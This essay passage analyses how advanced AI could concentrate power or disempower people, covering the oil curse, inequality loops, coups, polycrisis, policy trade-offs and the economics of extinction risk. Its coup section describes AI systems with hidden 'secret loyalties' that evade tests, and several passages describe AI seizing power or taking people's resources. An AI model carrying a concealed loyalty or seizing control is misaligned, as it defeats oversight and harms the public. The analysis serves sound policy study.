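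Broader studies also disagree. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), the political scientist Michael Ross found that since about 1980, dictatorships with oil have been less likely to become democracies than those without it. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo had followed individual countries over much longer periods and did not find that oil generally made them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and began keeping most of the profits. If they are right, who gets the oil money matters more than the oil itself. The evidence also suggests that oil does more to keep dictators in power than to bring down established democracies.

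AI could be much worse than oil in one respect, because it could replace workers and soldiers, while oil money can only pay them. Norwegians still do their country's work and pay income tax. The surviving oil democracies therefore show that people can keep power when the state has another large source of money, but they don't show that people could keep it if nobody needed them. AI may be less dangerous than oil in another respect, because oil is scarce, while an AI company may face rivals that offer a similar system for less. If competition keeps prices low, most of the benefit goes to the people who use AI, and neither a company nor a government can live on huge profits from it.

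### When inequality weakens democracy

Bell and Korinek (2023), in *AI's Economic Peril*, describe a loop that could start long before machines do all the work. AI increases inequality, which weakens democracy, and the weaker democracy then adopts policies that increase inequality further. They consider this separate from the danger that AI floods elections with false information.

The 2024 summary *AI's economic peril to democracy* explains that inequality gives rich people more political influence, encourages corruption and populism, and makes the public more discontented. It suggests that a sudden shock, such as large-scale job losses, could speed up the loop between inequality and weakened democracy, with lasting results: much larger income gaps and a weaker voice for ordinary citizens.

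Whether a loop settles down or runs away depends on how much of each change comes back. If every rise in inequality leads, through politics, to a further rise k times as large,

total rise = initial rise ÷ (1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. An initial rise of 10 points becomes about 14 points if k is 0.3, 20 if it is 0.5, and 100 if it is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, inequality keeps rising until something else stops it. Nobody has measured k, and it probably differs between countries and over time.

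American history since 1980 offers some support for the loop. The top rate of federal income tax fell from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988, and the incomes of the rich grew much faster than everyone else's over the following decades. But Ronald Reagan, who signed the tax cuts, won 49 of the 50 states in 1984, so voters may have chosen lower taxes without any weakening of democracy.

The loop can also run in the other direction. Inequality fell sharply in many rich countries between 1914 and the 1970s, as more people gained the vote and governments taxed the rich more heavily. The two world wars caused much of this decline by destroying fortunes and giving governments a reason to raise taxes, so voting alone doesn't explain it. Still, Bell and Korinek expect that measures to strengthen democracy could reduce inequality, which would in turn help democracy.

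### A deliberate seizure of power

A small group could also use AI to deliberately take power, even if it weren't rich. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, names leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials as most likely to try. It warns that they could succeed even in established democracies.

Anyone who plots a coup today needs help from many people. As *AI-enabled coups* points out, even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers moved slowly, and commanders later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag lawmakers out. Within about three hours, 190 lawmakers had gathered and voted unanimously to end martial law.

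Each extra participant in a plot could also expose it. If each had an independent 2% chance of doing so, to use an invented figure, a plot with 100 participants would have a 13% chance of staying secret (0.98^100), while one with five would have a 90% chance. If AI could do the work of the other 95 people, the plot would therefore be much easier to keep secret.

Forethought describes three ways in which advanced AI would make a coup easier:

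- **Loyalty to one leader.** A president or chief executive could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him.
- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody could build a system that appears to serve its users but takes orders from someone else, and that tests may fail to expose.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could control systems that are better than any human expert at planning, hacking or designing weapons, before anyone else has a defence.

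All three concern AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills that matter for taking power. Today's systems don't surpass them in all of those skills, and militaries still rely mostly on human soldiers. A secret loyalty is a particular worry because companies increasingly use AI to build its successors, which might inherit that loyalty.

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to write and enforce rules against this kind of misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several outside groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If one supplier's systems turned out to obey someone else in secret, an army could still use the other suppliers' systems. Enforcement is the weak point, because a head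 of state planning a coup may also control the regulator.

More equal incomes would do little to prevent a coup of this kind, because a general's access to weapons comes from his job, not his income. Reliable alignment could even help the plotters, who need systems that follow orders decent soldiers would refuse. But a reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that such a plot would also make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power. The plotters would have to trust their systems with weapons, and having many people supervise those systems would risk exposing the plot.

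### One decisive event or many smaller harms

Unlike a coup, gradual disempowerment could take decades. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes a related distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophes. In a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt event such as a takeover by superintelligent AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In an accumulative one, smaller harms from AI accumulate and weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Institutions break down in her accumulative scenario, while in the gradual disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues, they might work extremely well but no longer for people.

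Atoosa Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of all wealth. (In 2025, the richest 10% owned 75%.) Fake videos have left people unsure what to believe, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

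The logic behind the story is sound even if the details are guesses. Suppose a society faces five kinds of crisis, each with a 10% chance in a given year, and can cope with two at once but not three. If the crises are independent, the chance of three or more in the same year is about 0.9%. If distrust and poverty triple each crisis's chance to 30%, the chance of three or more becomes 19 times as high, at about 16%.

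One objection is that past collapses didn't cause human extinction. Kasirzadeh, much like Kemp, responds by pointing to how interconnected the modern world is. She cites COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread worldwide, but not that it would be permanent. It is also evidence of resilience, because power grids kept running, governments stayed in place, and scientists produced vaccines within a year.

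Her distinction does help with the dispute between people who fear superintelligence and Jacobin's Branko Marcetic, who thinks the harm AI already does makes the extinction debate largely irrelevant. If harms accumulate, faulty military software and mass surveillance could be early steps towards a catastrophe. But not every present harm is an existential risk, and anyone who calls one that still has to explain how it weakens society's ability to recover.

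*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) tries to supply that explanation. Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, uses "polycrisis" to mean a set of harms whose combined effect is worse than the sum of their separate effects. He deliberately assumes that AI doesn't relentlessly pursue a single goal, that no one country or company dominates the world at the start, and that change is slow enough for people to follow.

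His main argument is that some harms make it harder to deal with all the others. Inequality could do this in two ways. Unemployment and widening income gaps could cause unrest and weaken the state, as people who see no way into the elite try to overthrow it. Rich people, who have the most power to fix the problems, would also have less reason to do so if they could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong, and repeated emergencies use up the money and staff needed for the next one. During the pandemic, for example, Britain's hospitals had little capacity for anything else.

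Bales sees three ways such a crisis could end in existential catastrophe. A few people or states could gain permanent control, people could hand most decisions to AI systems that pursue the wrong targets, or AI could seize power from a society too weak to stop it. Concentrated power is easier to seize because a single strike can capture most of it. Bales mentions a historical theory that the Spanish conquered much of South America more easily than North America because power was more concentrated in South America.

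There is some tension between a state too weak to cope and a ruler strong enough to control everyone permanently. Bales suggests that a period of weakness could come first and give an authoritarian leader the chance to take over. He acknowledges that he focuses on how things could go wrong, and he doesn't weigh the harms against possible benefits, such as AI strengthening hospitals, cyber defences and tax collection. He makes a good case that inequality could worsen the danger from AI, but not that this is likely.

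### When would this threaten survival?

Kulveit and colleagues separate relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may live well and even grow richer, but control a shrinking part of what happens. In the absolute kind, they can no longer get what they need to live. The outcomes in this section range from an ordinary injustice to extinction:

| Outcome | Extinction? | Existential catastrophe? |
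|---|---|---|
| A rich elite dominates politics, but people can still remove it | No | No |
| A small group rules everyone and nobody can ever remove it | No | Yes |
| AI runs the world for good and keeps people comfortable | No | Yes, if people have permanently lost their say |
| AI runs the world and takes the land and energy people live on | Possibly | Yes |

Permanent rule by a few people isn't extinction, because the rulers are alive, but it could lead to extinction through a war or an engineered disease. An economy run by AI for its own purposes wouldn't guarantee that anyone survives. Kulveit and colleagues share Korinek and Stiglitz's fear that AI could take the resources people live on, and add that businesses could stop maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually gives up control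 in a way that leads to its extinction, with the last people probably dying between 2040 and 2050. This is one person's judgement, and it is far above most of the estimates in the surveys.

A very productive economy could easily afford to keep everyone alive. If world output grew 21-fold, as in the earlier example of an economy with abundant machines, and the population stayed the same, about 5% of that output would give every person today's average income. The rulers would need only a little goodwill to share that much. But growth wouldn't create much more land, and a little goodwill doesn't always reach the people who need it. Millions of children still die from preventable causes while rich countries give only a small part of their income in aid.

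Most of these outcomes would be unjust, but they would be existential catastrophes only if people could never undo them. Apartheid lasted more than forty years and Soviet communism more than seventy, and both ended partly because the rulers depended on people who stopped cooperating. Dictators also grow old, quarrel with their successors and lose wars. AI could weaken several of these limits. For example, a ruler with an automated army would depend less on soldiers, who can retire or change sides out of conscience. Still, nobody can be sure that a regime is permanent, and many that looked permanent have ended.

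A coup in one country would leave the others free, at least at first, and they could shelter the coup's opponents or resist the new regime's ambitions. It would threaten the whole world's future only if that country then came to dominate the rest. Gradual disempowerment is a slower and less certain danger, but it could happen in every country at once, because each would fear falling behind the others. That would make it harder to escape, since there might be no free country left to help.

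## Do measures against one danger reduce the other?

A law that allowed only one company to build advanced AI would end the race between developers, but it would also give that company's leaders great power. Publishing the most capable models for anyone to use would spread that power, but nobody could then stop a dangerous system from running. A government that fears both dangers therefore has to check how each measure against one danger affects the other danger.

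The table gives the likely effects of nine measures. These are judgements, because nobody has tried most of the measures on advanced AI. Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model.

| Measure | Loss of control | Power concentration | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing frontier training | Less likely | Somewhat less likely | Researchers and lawmakers get more time |
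| Licensing developers | Less likely | Could go either way | Inspectors can block unsafe systems, but large firms can best afford to comply |
| A single public project | Less likely | Much more likely | There is no race at home, but whoever runs the project controls the only leading system |
| Breaking up large firms | Probably more likely | Less likely | More rivals compete, each with a smaller lead |
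| Releasing model weights | More likely | Less likely | Many people can use the model, and nobody can recall it |
| Taxing AI profits | Little change | Less likely | Owners keep less, but racing usually still pays best |
| Public ownership stakes | Depends on the votes | Less for owners, possibly more for the government | Votes give the state a say in what companies build |
| Cash transfers | Little change | Somewhat less likely | People can refuse bad terms, but they depend on whoever pays them |
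| An international agreement | Less likely | Could go either way | It restrains states as well as firms, but may protect those already ahead |

Slowing the training of the most advanced models is the measure most likely to reduce both dangers. It would give alignment researchers more time to find a method that works, and legislators more time to decide who may use these systems and for what. The slowdown would have to apply to every leading developer, because any that were exempt would overtake the rest.

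An international agreement can also reduce both dangers, depending on its terms. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is probably part of the reason. But the treaty let the five states that already had nuclear weapons keep them in return for a promise to negotiate towards disarmament, and more than fifty years later all five still have them. An AI treaty could protect an American and Chinese lead in the same way.

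A licence could cover both dangers if developers had to show that a model is safe and that no single executive can secretly give it orders.

### Fewer developers or more?

The sharpest conflict is over the number of developers. Suppose each developer has an independent 3% chance (an invented figure) of losing control of its AI, even if it takes its time. The chance that at least one loses control is then 3% with one developer, 14% with five and 26% with ten. Racing would raise these chances by making every developer less careful. If loss of control were the only danger, the safest number of developers would be one or none.

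But a sole developer has no rival that could expose or resist its leaders. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a single public project so secret that Vice-President Harry Truman knew almost nothing about it. He got a full briefing in late April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president. A developer also may not slow down when it no longer has a rival. By the end of 1944, American intelligence had strong evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued, and Joseph Rotblat seems to have been the only scientist who left for that reason.

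Governments can soften the conflict, because many people can share control of a small number of developers. A single project could answer to several countries, admit outside inspectors and share its systems widely. A court could separate Google's AI laboratory from its cloud business, which rents computers to other developers such as Anthropic. This would weaken a powerful firm without adding another developer to the race. All these arrangements rely on rules that the people in charge may later want to change.

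### Would a wealth tax make AI safer?

Kaushik Basu, an economist at Cornell University and a former chief economic adviser to the Indian government, wants to start with the owners. Writing in Mint in September 2026, he calls proposals to pause or ban the most advanced AI sensible but doubts they will work, because a company or country that holds back alone may fall behind. He wants the United States to seek a global agreement but sees no reason to develop AI at full speed without one.

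He accepts that AI agents could turn on their creators, but finds it more realistic that a handful of super-rich people will use AI to end democracy and set up a worldwide dictatorship, "the North Korean model gone global". His remedy is a special tax on the largest fortunes, with the money going to people below a certain income.

Such a tax would reduce some people's power over AI much more than others'. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through his shares, and he would gradually lose votes if he had to sell some every year to pay the tax. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, so a wealth tax would hardly have reduced his power over the company. The tax also wouldn't solve the problem Basu begins with, because a company with poorer owners would still fall behind its competitors if it slowed down alone.

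Basu also thinks a balance of power may be safer than a monopoly. The only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when no other country had them. This is a fair argument against letting one state or company control advanced AI, but it rests on a single case from the end of a world war, and the later nuclear balance nearly failed during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A balance of power also does little to prevent loss of control, because the fear of retaliation that can keep a government from using a weapon can't stop an AI system that no government controls.

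### From the windfall clause to public stakes

Other proposals would share the future profits from AI. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggested that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough could produce them. The rate would rise with a company's profits, measured as a share of world output:

| Profits as a share of world output | Rate on this slice of profits | Share of all profits owed at the top of the slice |
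|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 18% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 47% |

A company with profits of $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would owe about $488 billion a year. The promise is cheap if a company makes it early. O'Keefe and colleagues supposed that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning that much by 2060. After discounting future costs by 10% a year, they put the expected cost at about $650 million, compared with the $414 million that the largest corporate donor gave away in 2015. If the chance were 50%, the expected cost would be about $32 billion, so companies have less reason to sign as a windfall becomes more likely.

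The clause mostly shares the gains after deployment. Its designers wanted companies to always have a reason to earn more and to be able to compete with rivals that hadn't signed, so it leaves the incentive to race largely in place. But they suggest that sharing the benefits across borders could make competition between countries less hostile. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, this would let the leader be more careful, because its rivals would lose less by coming second.

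A tax on profits has the same weakness. Suppose racing would earn a company $100 billion and a careful approach $80 billion. After a 25% tax, the company would keep $75 billion from racing or $60 billion from the careful approach, so racing would still be more profitable. A $30 billion charge on racing alone would reduce its profit to $70 billion, making the careful approach more profitable. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Greg Casar have called for new taxes on AI to pay for health care and jobs programmes, according to Truthout's *Sanders Proposes Sovereign Wealth Fund to Harness AI Profits for Public Good*. These programmes could help people who lose their jobs, but the taxes would make AI safer only if they fell more heavily on dangerous work.

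No leading developer appears to have signed a windfall clause. The closest thing was the limit OpenAI set in 2019 on what its investors could earn, with anything above it to go to the company's non-profit parent. OpenAI dropped the limit when it restructured in 2025. The non-profit now holds a 26% stake, according to the newsletter Law4Startups. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also had terms that depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence. In April 2026 the two companies agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which the software developer Willison (2026) interprets as the end of those terms.

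The debate has since moved to public ownership. In April, OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The fund would pay dividends to the public and help finance housing and other needs, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports. Sanders argues that AI companies built their systems on humanity's collective knowledge, which *Democratising AI* (2023) also gives as a reason for sharing their profits. Donald Trump has also shown interest, and planned to meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", according to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*

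Altman then proposed giving the American government about 5% of OpenAI. The newsletter writer Morin (2026) puts the stake's worth at $42.6 billion, based on the company's March valuation. That is about $125 for each American. Under Altman's plan, other leading developers would make similar contributions.

Sanders's plan could change what companies do before deployment, because the public's shares would carry votes. TechRadar's *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'* quotes him saying the fund would "block oligarch decisions that harm the American people". By contrast, the government got no votes or board seats when it took 10% of the chip maker Intel in 2025, according to *Wind of change*. Without votes, even a 50% stake would barely affect the race, because the other shareholders would still gain as much from each rise in the share price.

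If the government's stake in AI companies carried voting rights, it could create a new danger. A president who controlled half the votes in every leading AI company would have much of what an AI-enabled coup requires. A government that profits from AI might also hesitate to restrict it, although many governments collect large sums from tobacco taxes and still restrict smoking.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

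Slowing AI down also has a cost, because it could delay higher incomes and new medicines. The Stanford economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked what chance of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by a rate g and has a probability δ of killing everyone. It makes sense to continue for as long as

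δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Americans' choices about risk put the value of a year of life at around $250,000, and they consume about $40,000 a year each, so v is about 6. If AI raises growth to 10% a year, a yearly risk of 1% costs 6% and is worth taking. A yearly risk of 2% costs 12%, so society should stop at once.

As people become richer, v rises, because an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The speed depends on a number called γ. When someone's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if it is 2, and an eighth if it is 3. With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, society should stop once v reaches 10:

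| γ | Years of AI-driven growth | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Economists often use values of γ above 1, which imply much more caution. In another version of the model, the whole risk comes at once, when society first deploys the AI. With γ at 2, society should then accept a risk of at most 4.9% for growth of 10% a year, and only 7.1% for infinite consumption. Longer lives would raise the acceptable risk far more. If AI also halved the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model, the acceptable risk for 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 29%.

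Jones says he aims to show what the decision whether to stop AI depends on, not to settle it. He leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, though he acknowledges that many would disagree. Anyone who values humanity's survival for its own sake should accept less risk than his figures suggest.

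The model also connects poverty with AI risk. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a v of 2.5, and someone who consumes twice as much has a v of 13. At a yearly risk of 2%, the poorer person would gain from continuing AI development, while the average American would want to stop. At 1%, only the richer person would want to stop. Reducing poverty by means other than AI could therefore make people less willing to accept the risk from AI. However, the model assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, and someone who gets none of the gains has no reason to accept any of the risk.

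Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a revised version of a paper from 2025, consider a wider range of scenarios. They ask whether AI that does all valuable work better than people will arrive (p₁), whether it will then take over the main decisions (p₂), and whether its goals will be wrong from the start (p₃). If the goals are right at first, they could still go wrong later, when nobody can correct them (p₄). The chance of a disaster is

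p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If each probability is set at 50%, there is a 19% chance of disaster, a 6% chance of great abundance under a well-behaved AI, and a 75% chance that AI never takes over. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner think growth can explode only if AI takes over, because human decisions would otherwise slow it down. Even their best outcome could therefore be an existential catastrophe, since people might have permanently lost their say over the future.

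In Growiec and Prettner's main example, AI raises growth to 30% a year, γ is 1.5 and people discount the future by 3% a year. Society should then accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. If the risk keeps rising as consumption grows, society should never build the AI. With γ at 1, it should accept an immediate risk of up to 45%, but it would also be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Their calculation estimates the value of safety, but not how much safety the extra money would buy.

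The 0.28% limit on acceptable risk also depends on a doubtful choice of scale. The calculation expresses consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive, and its results fit a starting level of about 47,000 times that minimum, which is far too high. That level makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, while Jones puts it at 6. Using his value in the same formula raises the limit to about 16%. His value reflects small risks to individual lives and may be much too low for the end of humanity. But the choice determines whether forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 fall within the limit, because the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% are both above 0.28% and well below 16%.

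Growiec and Prettner add that a few political leaders and chief executives will probably make the decision, and that these people seem unusually willing to take risks with everyone's survival. If so, giving more people a say could reduce both the concentration of power and the danger of losing control of AI.

### Is there time to change the economy?

Growiec and Prettner collect forecasts, ranging from 2027 to 2047, of when AI will be able to do all valuable work. Economic systems usually take decades to change. Sweden built its welfare state between the 1930s and the 1970s. Russia moved to private ownership within a few years of the Soviet collapse, but amid the upheaval men's life expectancy fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994. If the earlier forecasts are right, replacing capitalism would probably take too long to reduce the danger from AI, and a rushed attempt could itself be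 dangerous.

Governments can pass narrow rules much faster than they can change their economic systems. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut the chemicals that caused it without doing so. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, which helped, but AI companies don't yet have a safe form of superintelligence to sell instead.

If advanced AI does not arrive until the 2040s, there is more time for economic reform. People who blame capitalism therefore have their own reason to support slowing AI development, even if they think limits on AI do not address the deeper problem.

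They can fairly reply that a technical solution may go unused without political change. If a safe method makes a developer slower, Basu's argument about unilateral restraint applies to it too. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other manufacturers use the design for free. American law required belts in new cars from 1968, yet in the early 1980s only about 14% of Americans wore them. Use rose sharply after states began requiring it in 1984. Saving most of the lives that seat belts could save took new laws, but not a different economic system.

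Technical and political work also make each other more valuable. Suppose there is a 50% chance that researchers solve the alignment problem in time, and a 50% chance that developers would then use the solution. The chance of success is 25%. Raising either probability to 80% increases the chance of success to 40%, and raising both to 80% increases it to 64%.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

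Political attention is limited, so warnings about extinction could harm efforts to deal with inequality and other present problems. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature*: "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned people to read five news headlines and short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In later versions, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much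 they would matter.

Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It didn't consistently make them less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing these harms. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

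In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was not quite statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about present harms. But they measured opinions straight after reading, among people who take online surveys, in the first half of 2024. Months of news coverage could have a different effect. The experiments also provide little evidence about politicians and charities, who have limited time and money. A parliamentary committee that uses its only hearing to discuss superintelligence can't use it to discuss job losses, even if its members care about both.

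Warnings about extinction may also win little public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings haven't produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They report that concern about AI rises when messages focus on nearer harms, such as threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. Campaigners who fear extinction might therefore do better to talk about jobs, but a law that protects jobs might do nothing to prevent a loss of control over AI.
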